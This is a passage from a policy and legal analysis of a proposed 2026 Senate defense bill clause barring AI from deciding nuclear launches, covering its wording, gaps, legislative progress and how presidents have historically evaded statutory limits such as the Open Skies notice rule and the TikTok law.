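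The Coons-Reed bill mattered most because of who wrote it. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's NDAA, and Coons is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defense spending bill. The Armed Services Committee finished its NDAA on June 10, two days after the two senators introduced their bill. The NDAA's AI provisions largely match those in the bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee also included substantial portions of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill.

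The Republican majority accepted this language into the bill's base text, the draft the committee starts from. That was a concession from a party whose president was at odds with Anthropic, and it spared the sponsors a fight over an amendment. But because no senator had to vote on the nuclear clause separately, there is no count of how many support it.

The committee left out some of what the other Democrats wanted. Gillibrand's bill would have banned AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons as well as their launch. The Arms Control Association considers the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals.

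### What the nuclear clause covers

The clause is one of three prohibitions in a proposed new section of the US Code, printed in full in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The other two roughly match the limits Anthropic had sought. The first restricts the use of AI to monitor or target people in the United States, and the second bars lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

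The nuclear clause is an outright prohibition that carries no penalty and would not need yearly renewal. But because it isn't a funding bar, an official who broke it would not obviously fall under the Antideficiency Act. It also shares the 2023 bill's weak verb, "use", which arguably leaves the Pentagon free to build and test an automatic launch system.

The bill's definitions are broad. It takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. It defines autonomy as a capability that makes an action automatic, or self-governing within set limits with minimal human oversight. A crude trigger, such as a seismic sensor wired to a launch circuit, is therefore covered even if it contains no AI. Unlike in the 2023 bill, the trigger need not be part of a weapon that selects and attacks targets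 by itself.

Taken alone, the definition of autonomy would cover even the fuze that sets off a warhead at a preset height. The word "decision" keeps the clause from outlawing fuzes, because a fuze only carries out what somebody has already decided. But the bill doesn't define "decision", and most of the hard cases depend on what it means.

Suppose an AI model reports an attack to the president and recommends one of four responses. Read narrowly, the clause permits this because the president still decides; read broadly, it forbids this because the Pentagon has used AI "for" the decision. The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail. Section 1638 endorses AI in early warning and planning, the new bill makes it policy to "maximize uses" of AI, and Strategic Command officials have said for years that they want it in the system. If the committee had meant to reverse all this, it would probably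 have written a clause longer than a dozen words.

The table applies the clause to several systems on its wording alone.

| System | Under the 2026 clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software launches missiles with no crew involved | Unlawful | The machine decides |
| Software detects an attack and orders a response that the president approved years earlier, and crews turn the keys | Probably unlawful | The president chose the response, but the machine decides to begin it |
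| A model ranks the options and the president picks one | Probably lawful | The president decides |
| Software alone checks whether a launch order is genuine | Probably lawful | The check comes after the decision |
| Software finds mobile missile launchers and proposes them as nuclear targets | Lawful | The clause does not mention targeting |

The second row shows the most important improvement on the earlier texts. Neither the 2023 bill nor Section 1638 clearly ruled out a system in which the president approves a launch in advance and software picks the moment, an arrangement that resembles Lowther and McGiffin's "dead hand". The 2026 bill's phrase "decision to initiate" covers such a system fairly well, because a machine that picks the moment starts the launch, whatever the president signed beforehand. A determined government lawyer could answer that the president made the decision in advance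 and the software merely recognized that its conditions had been met. That argument is possible only because the bill doesn't require the president to decide at the time of launch.

The fourth row shows what the clause leaves to Section 1638, which covers checking orders and calls for human action in carrying them out. If the clause became law, the two provisions would complement each other reasonably well, since the clause would set a firm rule on the decision and Section 1638 a soft one on its execution. Warning and advice would still depend on the executive pledge, as would decisions to end a nuclear exchange, which the clause does not mention.

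### Whom it binds, and what could override it

The clause binds "the Secretary", meaning the secretary of defense, and not the president, who decides on nuclear use. The committee's wording prevents the Pentagon from handing the decision to a machine, but it doesn't restrict which machines the president can consult. For example, it wouldn't apply if the president asked an AI system run by the White House whether to strike.

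In practice, the gap is smaller than it looks for launch, because the missiles, submarines, bombers and communications all belong to the secretary's department, and a machine could hardly launch a weapon without them. The gap is larger for advice, which can come from outside the department.

The prohibition opens with the words "except as may be provided in another statute". Congress could override the prohibition with a later statute even without this phrase, but the phrase makes an override easier to argue. A lawyer who claimed that some later, vaguer law permitted machine launch would otherwise have to show that Congress meant to set the prohibition aside. The phrase lets the lawyer argue instead that the later law falls under an exception the prohibition already allows.

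No official can waive the nuclear clause. The omission looks deliberate, because the same committee wrote a waiver elsewhere in the bill. Section 1654 stops the Pentagon from buying certain AI models that have not passed biosecurity tests, but lets the secretary set the requirement aside for "exigent circumstances or overriding national security needs". Such a waiver must be in writing and limited in time, and Congress must receive it within 30 days.

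However, Section 1647 contains a rule of construction near its end, an instruction on how to interpret everything before it. The rule provides that nothing in the section prevents "the lawful use of military capabilities", which is harmless because a use that the section forbids isn't lawful. The next part, which lacks the word "lawful", adds that nothing in the section prevents the rapid development and deployment of capabilities that rely on AI "in a national security crisis", a conflict or a war.

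A nuclear confrontation is clearly a national security crisis, so an administration that wanted to switch on an automatic response during one could argue that the section never applied. The better reading is that "deployment" means sending equipment into service, and that the prohibition on one particular use still governs the equipment once it is there. The administration's reading would suspend the prohibition in the only circumstances where anyone would want to break it. But a rival planning for the worst would have to allow for that reading, which is worse than a waiver in one respect, because the secretary would not have to sign a document, give a reason or tell Congress.

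The section's scope is also a problem. Its "requirements" apply to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI that supports particular steps in a lethal attack, including the "decision to engage" a target, which the bill defines as a determination by a human official. Read literally, the section covers AI that helps an official decide but might not cover AI that decides in the official's place, unless that AI also counts as an autonomous weapon.

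Congress can hardly have meant this, and the rest of the text supports a more sensible reading. The scope clause limits the section's requirements, while the nuclear clause appears under a separate heading, "prohibitions". If the scope clause also limited the prohibitions, it would severely weaken the one on domestic surveillance, which has nothing to do with lethal attacks. A lawyer defending the nuclear clause would probably win this argument, but it would be better for the negotiators to fix the wording than for officers to have the argument during an alert.

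The rule of construction ends by describing the whole section as "temporary in nature until the governed technologies mature" enough to need less direct oversight. It sets no date and names nobody to decide when that has happened, so the section would remain in force until Congress repealed it. The sentence is still an unfortunate message to a rival because it nearly implies that American restraint depends on the technology being immature, which is the kind of doubt that Yoder's work on reassurance raised. Without a date, it also lacks the benefits that Koremenos saw in a fixed term.

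### The rules on human judgment

Most of Section 1647 concerns conventional weapons. It would write into law much of the review process in Directive 3000.09, along with the directive's undefined standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The committee finished its bill five days after President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. If the section became law, the department could still rewrite its directive, but it could not drop the reviews.

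The committee tried to supply the missing definition by creating two levels of human judgment. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. Despite their name, the levels classify weapons by danger. They determine how thoroughly the Pentagon must test a system, but the Pentagon still mostly decides how much human control each level requires.

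The bill's list of features that a weapon must have is more substantive. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, to intervene or stop it, and to take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it. They must also receive enough information about its status and reasoning to understand what it is doing, and it must keep records for later review. The bill softens the whole list with "to the maximum extent practicable" and several items with "when appropriate given system design". The second phrase would matter for a ballistic missile, which nobody can call back after launch.

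The Pentagon would have to verify each system twice, once before formal development or prototyping and again before fielding. Each verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". That could be lenient for software, since a model can change a great deal in three years through updates that each look minor. The bill does call for more testing after significant changes, under the Pentagon's director of operational testing, but the Arms Control Association notes that the administration's budget request for the same year proposed cutting that office by two-thirds.

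Systems exempt from the reviews include mines, unarmed platforms, supervised defenses against sudden or massed attacks, and "systems that are not weapon systems". Software that interprets radar data in a warning center would probably be exempt under the last category. These exemptions do not apply to the three prohibitions.

The section would also create a central record of malfunctions and near misses, modeled on the reporting systems that airlines and pilots use. The secretary would report to the defense committees every year until January 31, 2037, on how the department was carrying out the section. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish those reports. A false alarm from warning software might never enter the central record, because the section covers only autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal attacks.

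Section 1653 would require the secretary to issue regulations within 180 days of the bill's enactment to ensure that the use of force stays under a "clear, accountable, and identifiable human chain of command and control". Decisions to authorize, start or end the use of force would have to be "attributable to human commanders and operators". The section doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it applies to them because it covers every weapon system.

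"Attributable" is a weaker word than it may appear, because an officer can be answerable for a decision that a machine in effect made, just as a ship's captain who was asleep during a collision is answerable for it. Holding someone accountable after a nuclear launch would also be of limited use.

The more practical part of Section 1653 deals with automation bias. It would require the Pentagon to run exercises that test whether commanders can question and override a system's output. This is the bill's closest approach to the problem of a president or general who approves every recommendation on the screen, but it covers only weapon systems, not separate advisory software. The regulations must also follow Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", so the Pentagon could change what they require by revising the directive, a risk that the 2023 bill had avoided.

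A third section, Section 1651, concerns Chinese products, although its title refers to a "prohibition on use of certain artificial intelligence". It would extend an existing ban on the Pentagon's use of DeepSeek to ten more companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and to any model derived from theirs.

### Launch without targeting

The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI for targeting. The argument for including it is that each of the president's prepared options is largely a list of targets. If AI drew up the list, the president would still make the decision but would be deciding less than it seems.

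Targeting is also closer to what worries China. China relies on mobile missiles for retaliation, and a promise about launch does not address its fear that software will learn to find them. That fear has a better basis than the idea that Washington wants a machine to start a war, which Beijing has little reason to believe.

The objections to a ban are mostly practical. Planners of conventional strikes, missile-defense crews and planners of nuclear strikes can all use the same satellite image of a missile launcher. A ban would have to define when finding the launcher becomes nuclear targeting, and analysts who use AI to find launchers could easily reuse the results for nuclear targeting. A foreign government would have almost no way to check compliance. The Pentagon might also argue that better targeting lets it plan with fewer or smaller warheads.

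These objections would make a targeting ban hard to write and even harder to pass. A rival would also learn more from it, by the logic of screening, because parts of the Pentagon plainly want AI for finding targets. The committee instead chose the restraint that requires the department to give up the least, as Chiba and colleagues' work on alliances would predict.

The rival in the worked example needed a law that would stop an unwilling government about one time in six. An outright prohibition with no waiver could plausibly do that, since Pentagon lawyers would have to advise against a system that broke it, and contractors would hesitate to build something their customer could not lawfully use. The crisis language, however, makes the law less likely to stop such a government. Because the clause was so easy for the committee to accept, the rival would learn little from its passage about whether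 the government preferred restraint anyway.

### Reasons at home

The reasons Section 1647 gives for human oversight are the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules, rules of engagement, and the privacy and civil liberties of Americans. They do not include persuading China or Russia, and the section has no counterpart to the 2023 bill's one finding that mentioned both countries.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the bill describes the section as codifying the Pentagon's review process, with human-judgment standards, testing requirements, "prohibited uses" and a repository for incidents. The entry doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The summary's preface calls China, Russia, Iran and North Korea "an axis of aggressors". A Chinese official who went on to read the bill would reach a section against reducing the American force of intercontinental missiles, and another on theater-range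 nuclear capabilities, some way before the clause on launch.

The clause's domestic origin gives it one advantage as a signal. Governments often make reassuring statements because they want to be believed, and rivals discount them for that reason. The senators were worried about surveillance, accountability and a quarrel with a software company, and had no motive to feign restraint for Beijing. They wrote the clause because they did not fully trust their own Defense Department, which a foreign government can easily believe.

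The clause addresses who sets the limits on the Pentagon's use of AI, which was the question raised by the Anthropic dispute. The text shows little sign that the committee considered whether a rival could rely on those limits. A drafter with foreign readers in mind would not have called the restraint temporary or excused deployments in a crisis, and might also have required a public report or named the president.

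### The votes in committee and on the floor

The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9. Slotkin, Gillibrand and Kelly voted against it, although each had sponsored limits on military AI and the bill included substantial parts of Kelly's limits.

Gillibrand may have objected to the AI provisions because they omitted her ban on nuclear targeting, and all three may have wanted stronger protection against surveillance. But they were voting on the whole NDAA, which supported $1.15 trillion in military spending in the middle of a war with Iran that many Democrats opposed. The bill would also rename the Department of Defense the Department of War and restrict women's sports at the service academies by sex. Opposition to the nuclear clause itself is the least likely explanation for their votes.

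In July, Senate Democrats blocked the bill to protest the administration's handling of the Iran war, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reports. A Chinese analyst counting votes would have seen Democrats block a bill containing a restraint written mainly by Democrats, for reasons unrelated to the restraint.

The House acted first on its own version, H.R. 8800. Its Armed Services Committee approved the bill late on June 4 after heated debates over the war, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Four days later, Coons and Reed introduced the text on which the Senate's prohibition rests. The full House passed the bill on July 22. Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026) reports a vote of 216 to 212, largely along party lines. Speaker Mike Johnson's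 *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) emphasizes maintaining "the most lethal" fighting force in the world.

A four-vote margin is unusual for a bill that normally draws support from both parties. The fiscal 2025 act, which carried Section 1638, passed the House by 141 votes. A narrow majority gives every faction more power over what stays in the final text, and a one-sentence prohibition with no funding attached is easy to trade away. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon. That may have helped the AI provisions, since legislators who distrust a department are more willing to write the department's own policies into law.

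In July, Don Beyer, a sponsor of the 2023 bill, joined Representatives Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs in sponsoring another House bill on military AI. Barrett is a Republican, so the House effort had sponsors from both parties, as it did in 2023 when Ken Buck joined.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Senate was slow to act on its version. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only come out of committee.

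By December the NDAA had become tied to the budget. Government funding was due to run out on December 11, and on December 3 Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining a stopgap spending measure, the NDAA and other bills in a single package. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Thune told reporters the defense bill had "come together" well enough to pass if it were attached to another bill.

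The same talks included a much harder restraint on the president. Senate Republicans were reportedly becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that could block money for offensive operations against Iran while funding other military needs, though it was unclear whether Trump and House Republicans would accept it. That proposal, aimed at operations the president was conducting at the time, dominated the negotiations, while the nuclear clause, which forbids something the Pentagon says it does not want to do, attracted hardly any attention.

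On December 7 senators were preparing to release the text of the package, possibly that day. House Republican leaders preferred to pass the stopgap alone and consider the NDAA the following week with the farm bill and other legislation, according to Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026). The compromise text was not yet public, so nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether the prohibition had survived or how it was worded.

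Negotiators loosened the wording of Section 1638 in 2024, which is a discouraging precedent. They could loosen the 2026 proposal too, by changing "may not" to "should not" or by adding a waiver. They could also improve the clause, for example by stating that the language on crises does not apply to the three prohibitions.

If the package fails, the bill dies when the current Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors will have to start again in a friendlier House. Democrats won the November elections, and Rosenberg and Rainey describe their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, as the presumptive speaker from January 3. A new bill would still need the signature of the same president, or enough votes to override a veto.

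A rival should not read much into the NDAA failing over Iran or the budget. It would have more reason for concern if the bill passed without the clause. Foreign analysts can compare the committee's text with the final one, and the deletion would be hard to explain because the Pentagon says it already observes such limits.

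## How a president can escape a statutory restraint

Even if Congress enacts the 2026 prohibition, a later president who wants to let a machine start a nuclear launch will have ways around it. Some are lawful and public, while others work because nobody can object in time or because nobody finds out. Presidents have used each of them to avoid other laws, and two of the clearest cases directly affected Russia and China.

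### Repeal, expiry, waivers and narrow readings

The simplest way out is to persuade Congress to repeal the law, as happened with a 1990s ban on developing low-yield nuclear weapons. Deeks and Waxman (2023), in *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?*, found only one law, on antipersonnel landmines, that had limited a president's use of a weapon already in the arsenal. Congress repealed it before it changed how the armed forces used the mines.

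A law that needs yearly renewal is even easier to escape. The president can block the renewal with a veto if a little over a third of one chamber votes to sustain it, although vetoing a whole defense bill over one clause does political damage.

A waiver can let a president avoid carrying out a law without any vote. In 1995 Congress passed an act to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem by 1999, but it let the president suspend the act's penalty for six months at a time on national security grounds. Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama signed the waiver repeatedly, and the embassy did not move until 2018, though nobody had broken the law.

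An administration can also stay within the text by reading it narrowly. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president about 60 days to end "hostilities" that Congress has not authorized. In 2011 the Obama administration kept American aircraft in the Libya campaign well past that limit. It argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities because it involved no American ground troops and little risk of casualties. The resolution does not define "hostilities", and the 2026 clause does not define "decision". If a law required "human control" without defining it, a government lawyer could argue that an officer who had ninety seconds to press a stop button had control.

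### The Open Skies withdrawal

A president who finds the text too clear to read narrowly can claim it is unconstitutional. The claim often appears first in a signing statement, a written comment a president issues when signing a bill. The Treaty on Open Skies shows what can follow.

The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. President George H. W. Bush signed it in 1992, and it took effect in 2002. By the late 2010s American officials were complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and that Russia learned more from its flights over the United States than the United States learned from its flights over Russia. Some members of Congress valued the treaty and feared that President Trump would leave it.

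In 2019 the House's defense bill for fiscal 2020 barred the Pentagon from spending that year's money on leaving the treaty unless certain conditions were met. The Justice Department objected that only the president could decide to withdraw. Negotiators then replaced the bar with a milder rule, Section 1234 of the National Defense Authorization Act. It required the secretaries of state and defense to tell Congress, at least 120 days before the United States gave the other members formal notice, that withdrawal served national security and that they had consulted those members.

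Trump signed the act in December 2019. He said in his signing statement that he would apply the rule only where advance notice was "feasible and consistent with" his exclusive constitutional powers. On May 22, 2020, the two secretaries told Congress that the United States was leaving, and the administration notified the treaty's members without waiting.

The United States probably left the treaty only because the administration ignored the 120-day wait. The treaty required six months' notice, so the withdrawal took effect on November 22, 2020. If the administration had obeyed the law, it could not have given notice before September 19, and the withdrawal would have taken effect in March 2021, two months after Joe Biden became president. Biden could have canceled it with a letter before then. A former Canadian negotiator proposed that the other members stop the treaty's clock at one minute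 to midnight on November 21 and wait for Biden, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (2020). They did not, and Biden later chose not to rejoin.

Congress did little in response. Schoenberger's *Engel and Smith Cite Violation of Section 1234 of NDAA* reports that the chairmen of the House's foreign affairs and armed services committees protested on the day of the announcement. Members introduced text declaring that the withdrawal had broken the law, but Congress never passed it.

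The legal reasoning came from the Office of Legal Counsel, a group of Justice Department lawyers whose opinions bind the rest of the executive branch. Its *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) argues that the president alone carries out treaties and speaks for the country abroad, so Congress may not delay a withdrawal by even four months. The office considered reading the statute to require only that the two secretaries make their best efforts to give notice, which would have avoided a constitutional conflict. It rejected that reading because a president must ensure that subordinates obey a valid law, and then concluded that this law was invalid.

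The Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021) points out that no court has ever accepted that presidents hold this power exclusively. It also describes how Congress overrode President Reagan's veto in 1986 of a law that required the secretary of state to end an air services agreement with South Africa. The executive branch objected on constitutional grounds but complied.

The opinion's argument also leaves room for a law on nuclear AI. The office distinguished the notice rule from laws that regulate war or foreign commerce, where it accepted that Congress has significant powers. A ban on machine launch governs how the Pentagon runs its weapons and does not require the president to say anything to a foreign government. But the case still gives a rival good reason to worry, because the Trump administration broke a modest, recent and unambiguous rule about arms control and faced almost no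 consequences.

### May Congress limit how a president uses nuclear weapons?

The Constitution divides control of the armed forces between Congress and the president. Congress declares war, raises armies, makes rules for the forces and controls their funding. The president is commander in chief. The text does not settle which branch prevails when Congress forbids the president to use a weapon in a particular way.

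Courts usually start from a case about steel. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over private steel mills to keep them running. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. An opinion in that case by Justice Robert Jackson became the standard test, and Mulligan (2017), in *Legislation Limiting the President’s Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*, applies it to nuclear launch. It has three categories:

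1. **Congress has authorized the act.** The president's power is at its greatest.
2. **Congress has not addressed it.** The president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the two branches may share power or where nobody is sure who holds it.
3. **Congress has forbidden it.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and the president wins only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone.

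A president who automated nuclear launch today would probably fall in the second category, since Section 1638 forbids nothing. The 2026 clause would put the same president in the third. Even a law that nobody can enforce in court would leave the president's lawyers with a much harder position to defend.

The dispute is then over which powers belong to the president alone. Those who favor broad presidential power say that Congress may decide whether to fight and what to buy, but not how to fight. Early in the "war on terror", George W. Bush's Justice Department argued that Congress could not regulate the detention and interrogation of prisoners because these resembled battlefield tactics, but it later retreated from that position. The Obama and Trump administrations made narrower claims about laws limiting prisoner transfers from Guantanamo Bay.

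History mostly favors Congress. *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (Barron and Lederman, 2008) traces the dispute from the founding and finds that Congress had long helped set the terms of battle, and that presidents had generally accepted its limits until recently. Congress has also regulated the handling of nuclear weapons since the early days of the arsenal. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of them to a civilian commission, which could transfer them to the military only at the president's direction. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (Rudesill, 2021) argues that legal and military developments over three decades have strengthened the case for further limits, and offers a model statute.

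A ban on machine launch raises two difficulties that other limits avoid, the first of which concerns self-defense. Courts have long accepted that a president may repel an attack without waiting for Congress. A 2017 bill avoided this problem by requiring a declaration of war only for the first use of nuclear weapons. A ban on machine launch has to cover retaliation after an attack has begun, because that is the usual reason for wanting such a machine. Deeks and Waxman think a president might be able to override even a generally valid ban in a narrow set of cases where the nation's survival was at stake.

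The other difficulty is the chain of command. Attorney General Jeremiah Black advised in 1860 that a president may decide which officer performs which duty, and the Justice Department has since taken a similar view. Deeks and Waxman suggest that, by this reasoning, a president might be free to assign a duty to a machine. Supporters of a ban can answer that it protects the president's authority as commander in chief, because a machine that picks the moment of launch takes that decision from the one person elected to make it. This seems the better argument, because the cases about choosing officers rest on the assumption that an officer can receive an order, question it and answer for the result.

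The 2026 clause is also easier to defend than many proposals because it gives Congress no part in a launch and requires only that the decision stay with people in the executive branch. Brookings' *Nuclear command and control*, a summary of an expert discussion, suggests that such rules attract fewer constitutional objections than outright bans on nuclear use and may work better for that reason.

Congress's authority is strongest when it decides which weapons to buy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Can Congress Limit the President's Power to Launch Nuclear Weapons?*, ending the production of nuclear weapons by refusing to pay for it is probably well within Congress's power, but limits on weapons already in the arsenal are much more open to dispute. Deeks and Waxman therefore recommend changing the 2023 bill to bar money to *develop* an automated launch system rather than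 money to *use* one. That would make the restriction a decision about which weapons the country should own, whereas a restriction on use invites the objection that Congress is intruding on the president's power as commander-in-chief.

But presidents have disregarded funding bars too. In 2011 Congress forbade the White House science office to spend money on dealings with China. The Office of Legal Counsel advised that the bar was unconstitutional where it interfered with diplomacy, and the science office went ahead and hosted Chinese officials. Congress's auditors concluded that the office had broken both the bar and the Antideficiency Act, but nobody was prosecuted. The case is only limited evidence that a president would disregard a funding bar on weapons, because the sums were trivial and the president's claim to conduct diplomacy is stronger than any claim to build weapons without funds.

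### The law against leaving NATO

After Open Skies, Congress wrote a stronger law. Section 1250A of the fiscal 2024 NDAA forbids the president to withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It bars spending on an unapproved withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes it as apparently the first statute to prohibit a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally. Its lead sponsors were the Democrat Tim Kaine and the Republican Marco Rubio, who is now secretary of state.

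The NATO withdrawal law improves on Section 1234 in ways a nuclear law could copy. It names the president, combines a prohibition with a funding bar, and has no waiver. When Biden signed it, his lawyers debated whether to question its constitutionality and decided to issue no statement, according to Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026), an account of a meeting of legal experts and congressional staff. A court could treat that silence as a sign that the executive branch accepted the limit.

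An earlier version of the law would have set up a useful process for the House or Senate to authorize a lawsuit, but negotiators dropped it to avoid losing the whole provision. The Polish Institute of International Affairs calls the law's protection incomplete for this reason in *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law*.

The law against leaving NATO without approval has not yet faced a real test. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving the alliance. By early October he had not withdrawn. The law may have deterred him, or he may have had other reasons to stay. Some members of Congress evidently doubt that the law is enough. *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026) reports that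 in September two members, one from each party, introduced another bill against leaving without approval.

European governments worry less that the United States will formally leave NATO than that it will stay and keep the alliance from working, for example by leaving posts empty or blocking exercises. The law on withdrawal does not prevent that. A ban on letting a machine launch nuclear weapons has a similar weakness. A president could keep a person in the launch process, as the law required, but give that person so little time and information that the machine in effect decided.

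### Beijing and the TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress passed, by large majorities, a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. If ByteDance did not sell, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving the app or face heavy fines. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, two days before it took effect. TikTok went offline in the United States for about 14 hours.

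Trump took office the day after the TikTok ban took effect and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it. The law allowed a single 90-day extension, but only if the president first certified to Congress that a sale was under way. Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't* describes how Trump instead repeatedly promised that the department would take no action. The waiver's strict conditions did not restrain him, because ignoring the law was easier than meeting them.

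In the letters published as the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), the attorney general told Apple, Google and other companies that they had committed no violation. The attorney general combined two ways of escaping the statute, declining to enforce it and claiming that, "properly read", it does not intrude on the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs. The department also promised Apple and Google that the government was giving up its claims against them for good. It said it would go to court to defend its exclusive right to enforce the law, which discouraged anyone else from trying.

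Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, rejects this reasoning. A court may choose between plausible readings of an unclear law to avoid a constitutional problem, but this law was clear. Regulating foreign commerce is also one of Congress's central powers. On the department's theory, a president could suspend any law that interfered with foreign policy. Rozenshtein also doubts that the promises would bind a later administration.

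ByteDance completed a deal on January 22, 2026, a year after the law took effect. The technology company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together took 45 percent of the American business, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). The law bars ByteDance from having an operational relationship with that business, and ABC News' *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026) reports that some experts doubt whether the deal fully addresses the national security concerns behind the law. Gordon (2026) notes in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the deal looks much like a plan ByteDance had proposed years before.

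China therefore saw firsthand that a president could suspend a national security law for a year after Congress and the courts had endorsed it. The suspension favored China, but a Chinese official will still remember it when asking whether Congress can hold a president to a nuclear restraint.

The comparison is limited because the TikTok law regulated private companies and so depended on the Justice Department to threaten them. A ban on machine launch would apply to the government itself, and most officials follow the law without any threat of prosecution. Non-enforcement would matter if the Pentagon broke the ban and the attorney general declined to charge anyone. A funding bar would carry the Antideficiency Act's criminal penalties, but no official is known to have been convicted under that act since it passed in the nineteenth century. An officer would still have to consider that the next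 attorney general might bring charges, since most federal crimes can be prosecuted for five years.

### Secrecy

Unlike the other routes, a secret breach may leave no public trace for years. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally required a court order before the government could wiretap people in the United States for intelligence purposes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls and messages without a court order. The administration told a few members of Congress, who could not discuss the program. The public learned of it from a newspaper in December 2005, and the Justice Department then defended it partly by arguing that Congress could not restrict the commander in chief in this way.

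Legal opinions can also stay hidden. The Office of Legal Counsel gave its advice on Open Skies in May 2020 but did not release the full opinion until December, after the withdrawal was final. The TikTok letters became public only in July 2025, through a Freedom of Information Act request.

Nuclear command and control is among the most secret parts of the American government, so a classified legal opinion that an automatic response did not count as a machine's "decision" might never reach the officials who could challenge it. Because the 2026 clause requires no specific report on nuclear launch software, an administration could keep such an opinion secret for years without lying to anyone.

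### Why courts rarely step in

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury of their own that the unlawful act caused and a court can remedy. Suppose the Pentagon secretly allows software to order a launch. Everyone is now in more danger, but judges regard a harm that the whole public shares as a matter for politics. After a launch, many people would have concrete injuries, but a lawsuit would come too late to help them.

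The experts at the Brookings meeting identified several possible plaintiffs for a NATO case, including Americans who work for the alliance and a Virginia university with a NATO contract. A case over an automated launch system would have few comparable plaintiffs. An officer ordered to operate the system might try to sue, but would have to know that it existed and that the order was unlawful.

Members of Congress would also struggle to sue. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that individual legislators generally can't sue over an injury to Congress as an institution. A whole chamber has a better chance, especially in a dispute over spending. In 2020 a federal appeals court let the House sue over Trump's spending on a border wall, reasoning that unauthorized spending had injured the House's constitutional role. The Supreme Court later vacated the ruling because the dispute had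 ended. This gives drafters another reason to prefer a funding bar. The 2026 clause lacks one, so the House could argue only that the Pentagon had broken a law, which is a weaker basis for a suit.

A court might also decline a case because it raises a "political question", one for the elected branches to settle. The leading example is *Goldwater v. Carter*. When President Carter recognized the government in Beijing, he announced that he would end the American defense treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The trial court ruled for them, but the appeals court reversed. In December 1979, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing argument. Four justices called it a political question. Justice Lewis Powell also voted to dismiss, but only because Congress had not formally opposed the president. He wrote that if it had, the Court would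 have had a duty to decide.

In a 2012 case about whether an American born in Jerusalem could have "Israel" listed on a passport, the Supreme Court held that judges may decide whether a law that a president refuses to follow is constitutional. The 2026 clause would therefore weaken the political-question objection. It would not help anyone establish standing, because it would give no one a right of their own like the one the family in the passport case had.

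### What can still hold a president to the law

If a president ignores a restraint, appropriators can punish him by cutting money for something else. The threat is real because every administration needs a defense budget, but Congress didn't use it over the Open Skies Treaty. The threat works best when members of the president's own party see the violation as an offense against Congress, not just against the other party.

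Hearings are easier to arrange. Each spring, a senator can ask the head of Strategic Command, under oath, whether any system can order a launch without a person. A general who has to answer that question every year will ask subordinates about it beforehand. If part of the answer is classified, cleared members can hear that part in private.

Inspectors general can look at records that Congress never sees, but the secretary of defense may stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive operational plans if the secretary tells Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed that inspector general and more than a dozen others without the 30 days' notice the law requires. The Justice Department had objected to such notice rules since 1977, for much the same reasons it later gave about Open Skies.

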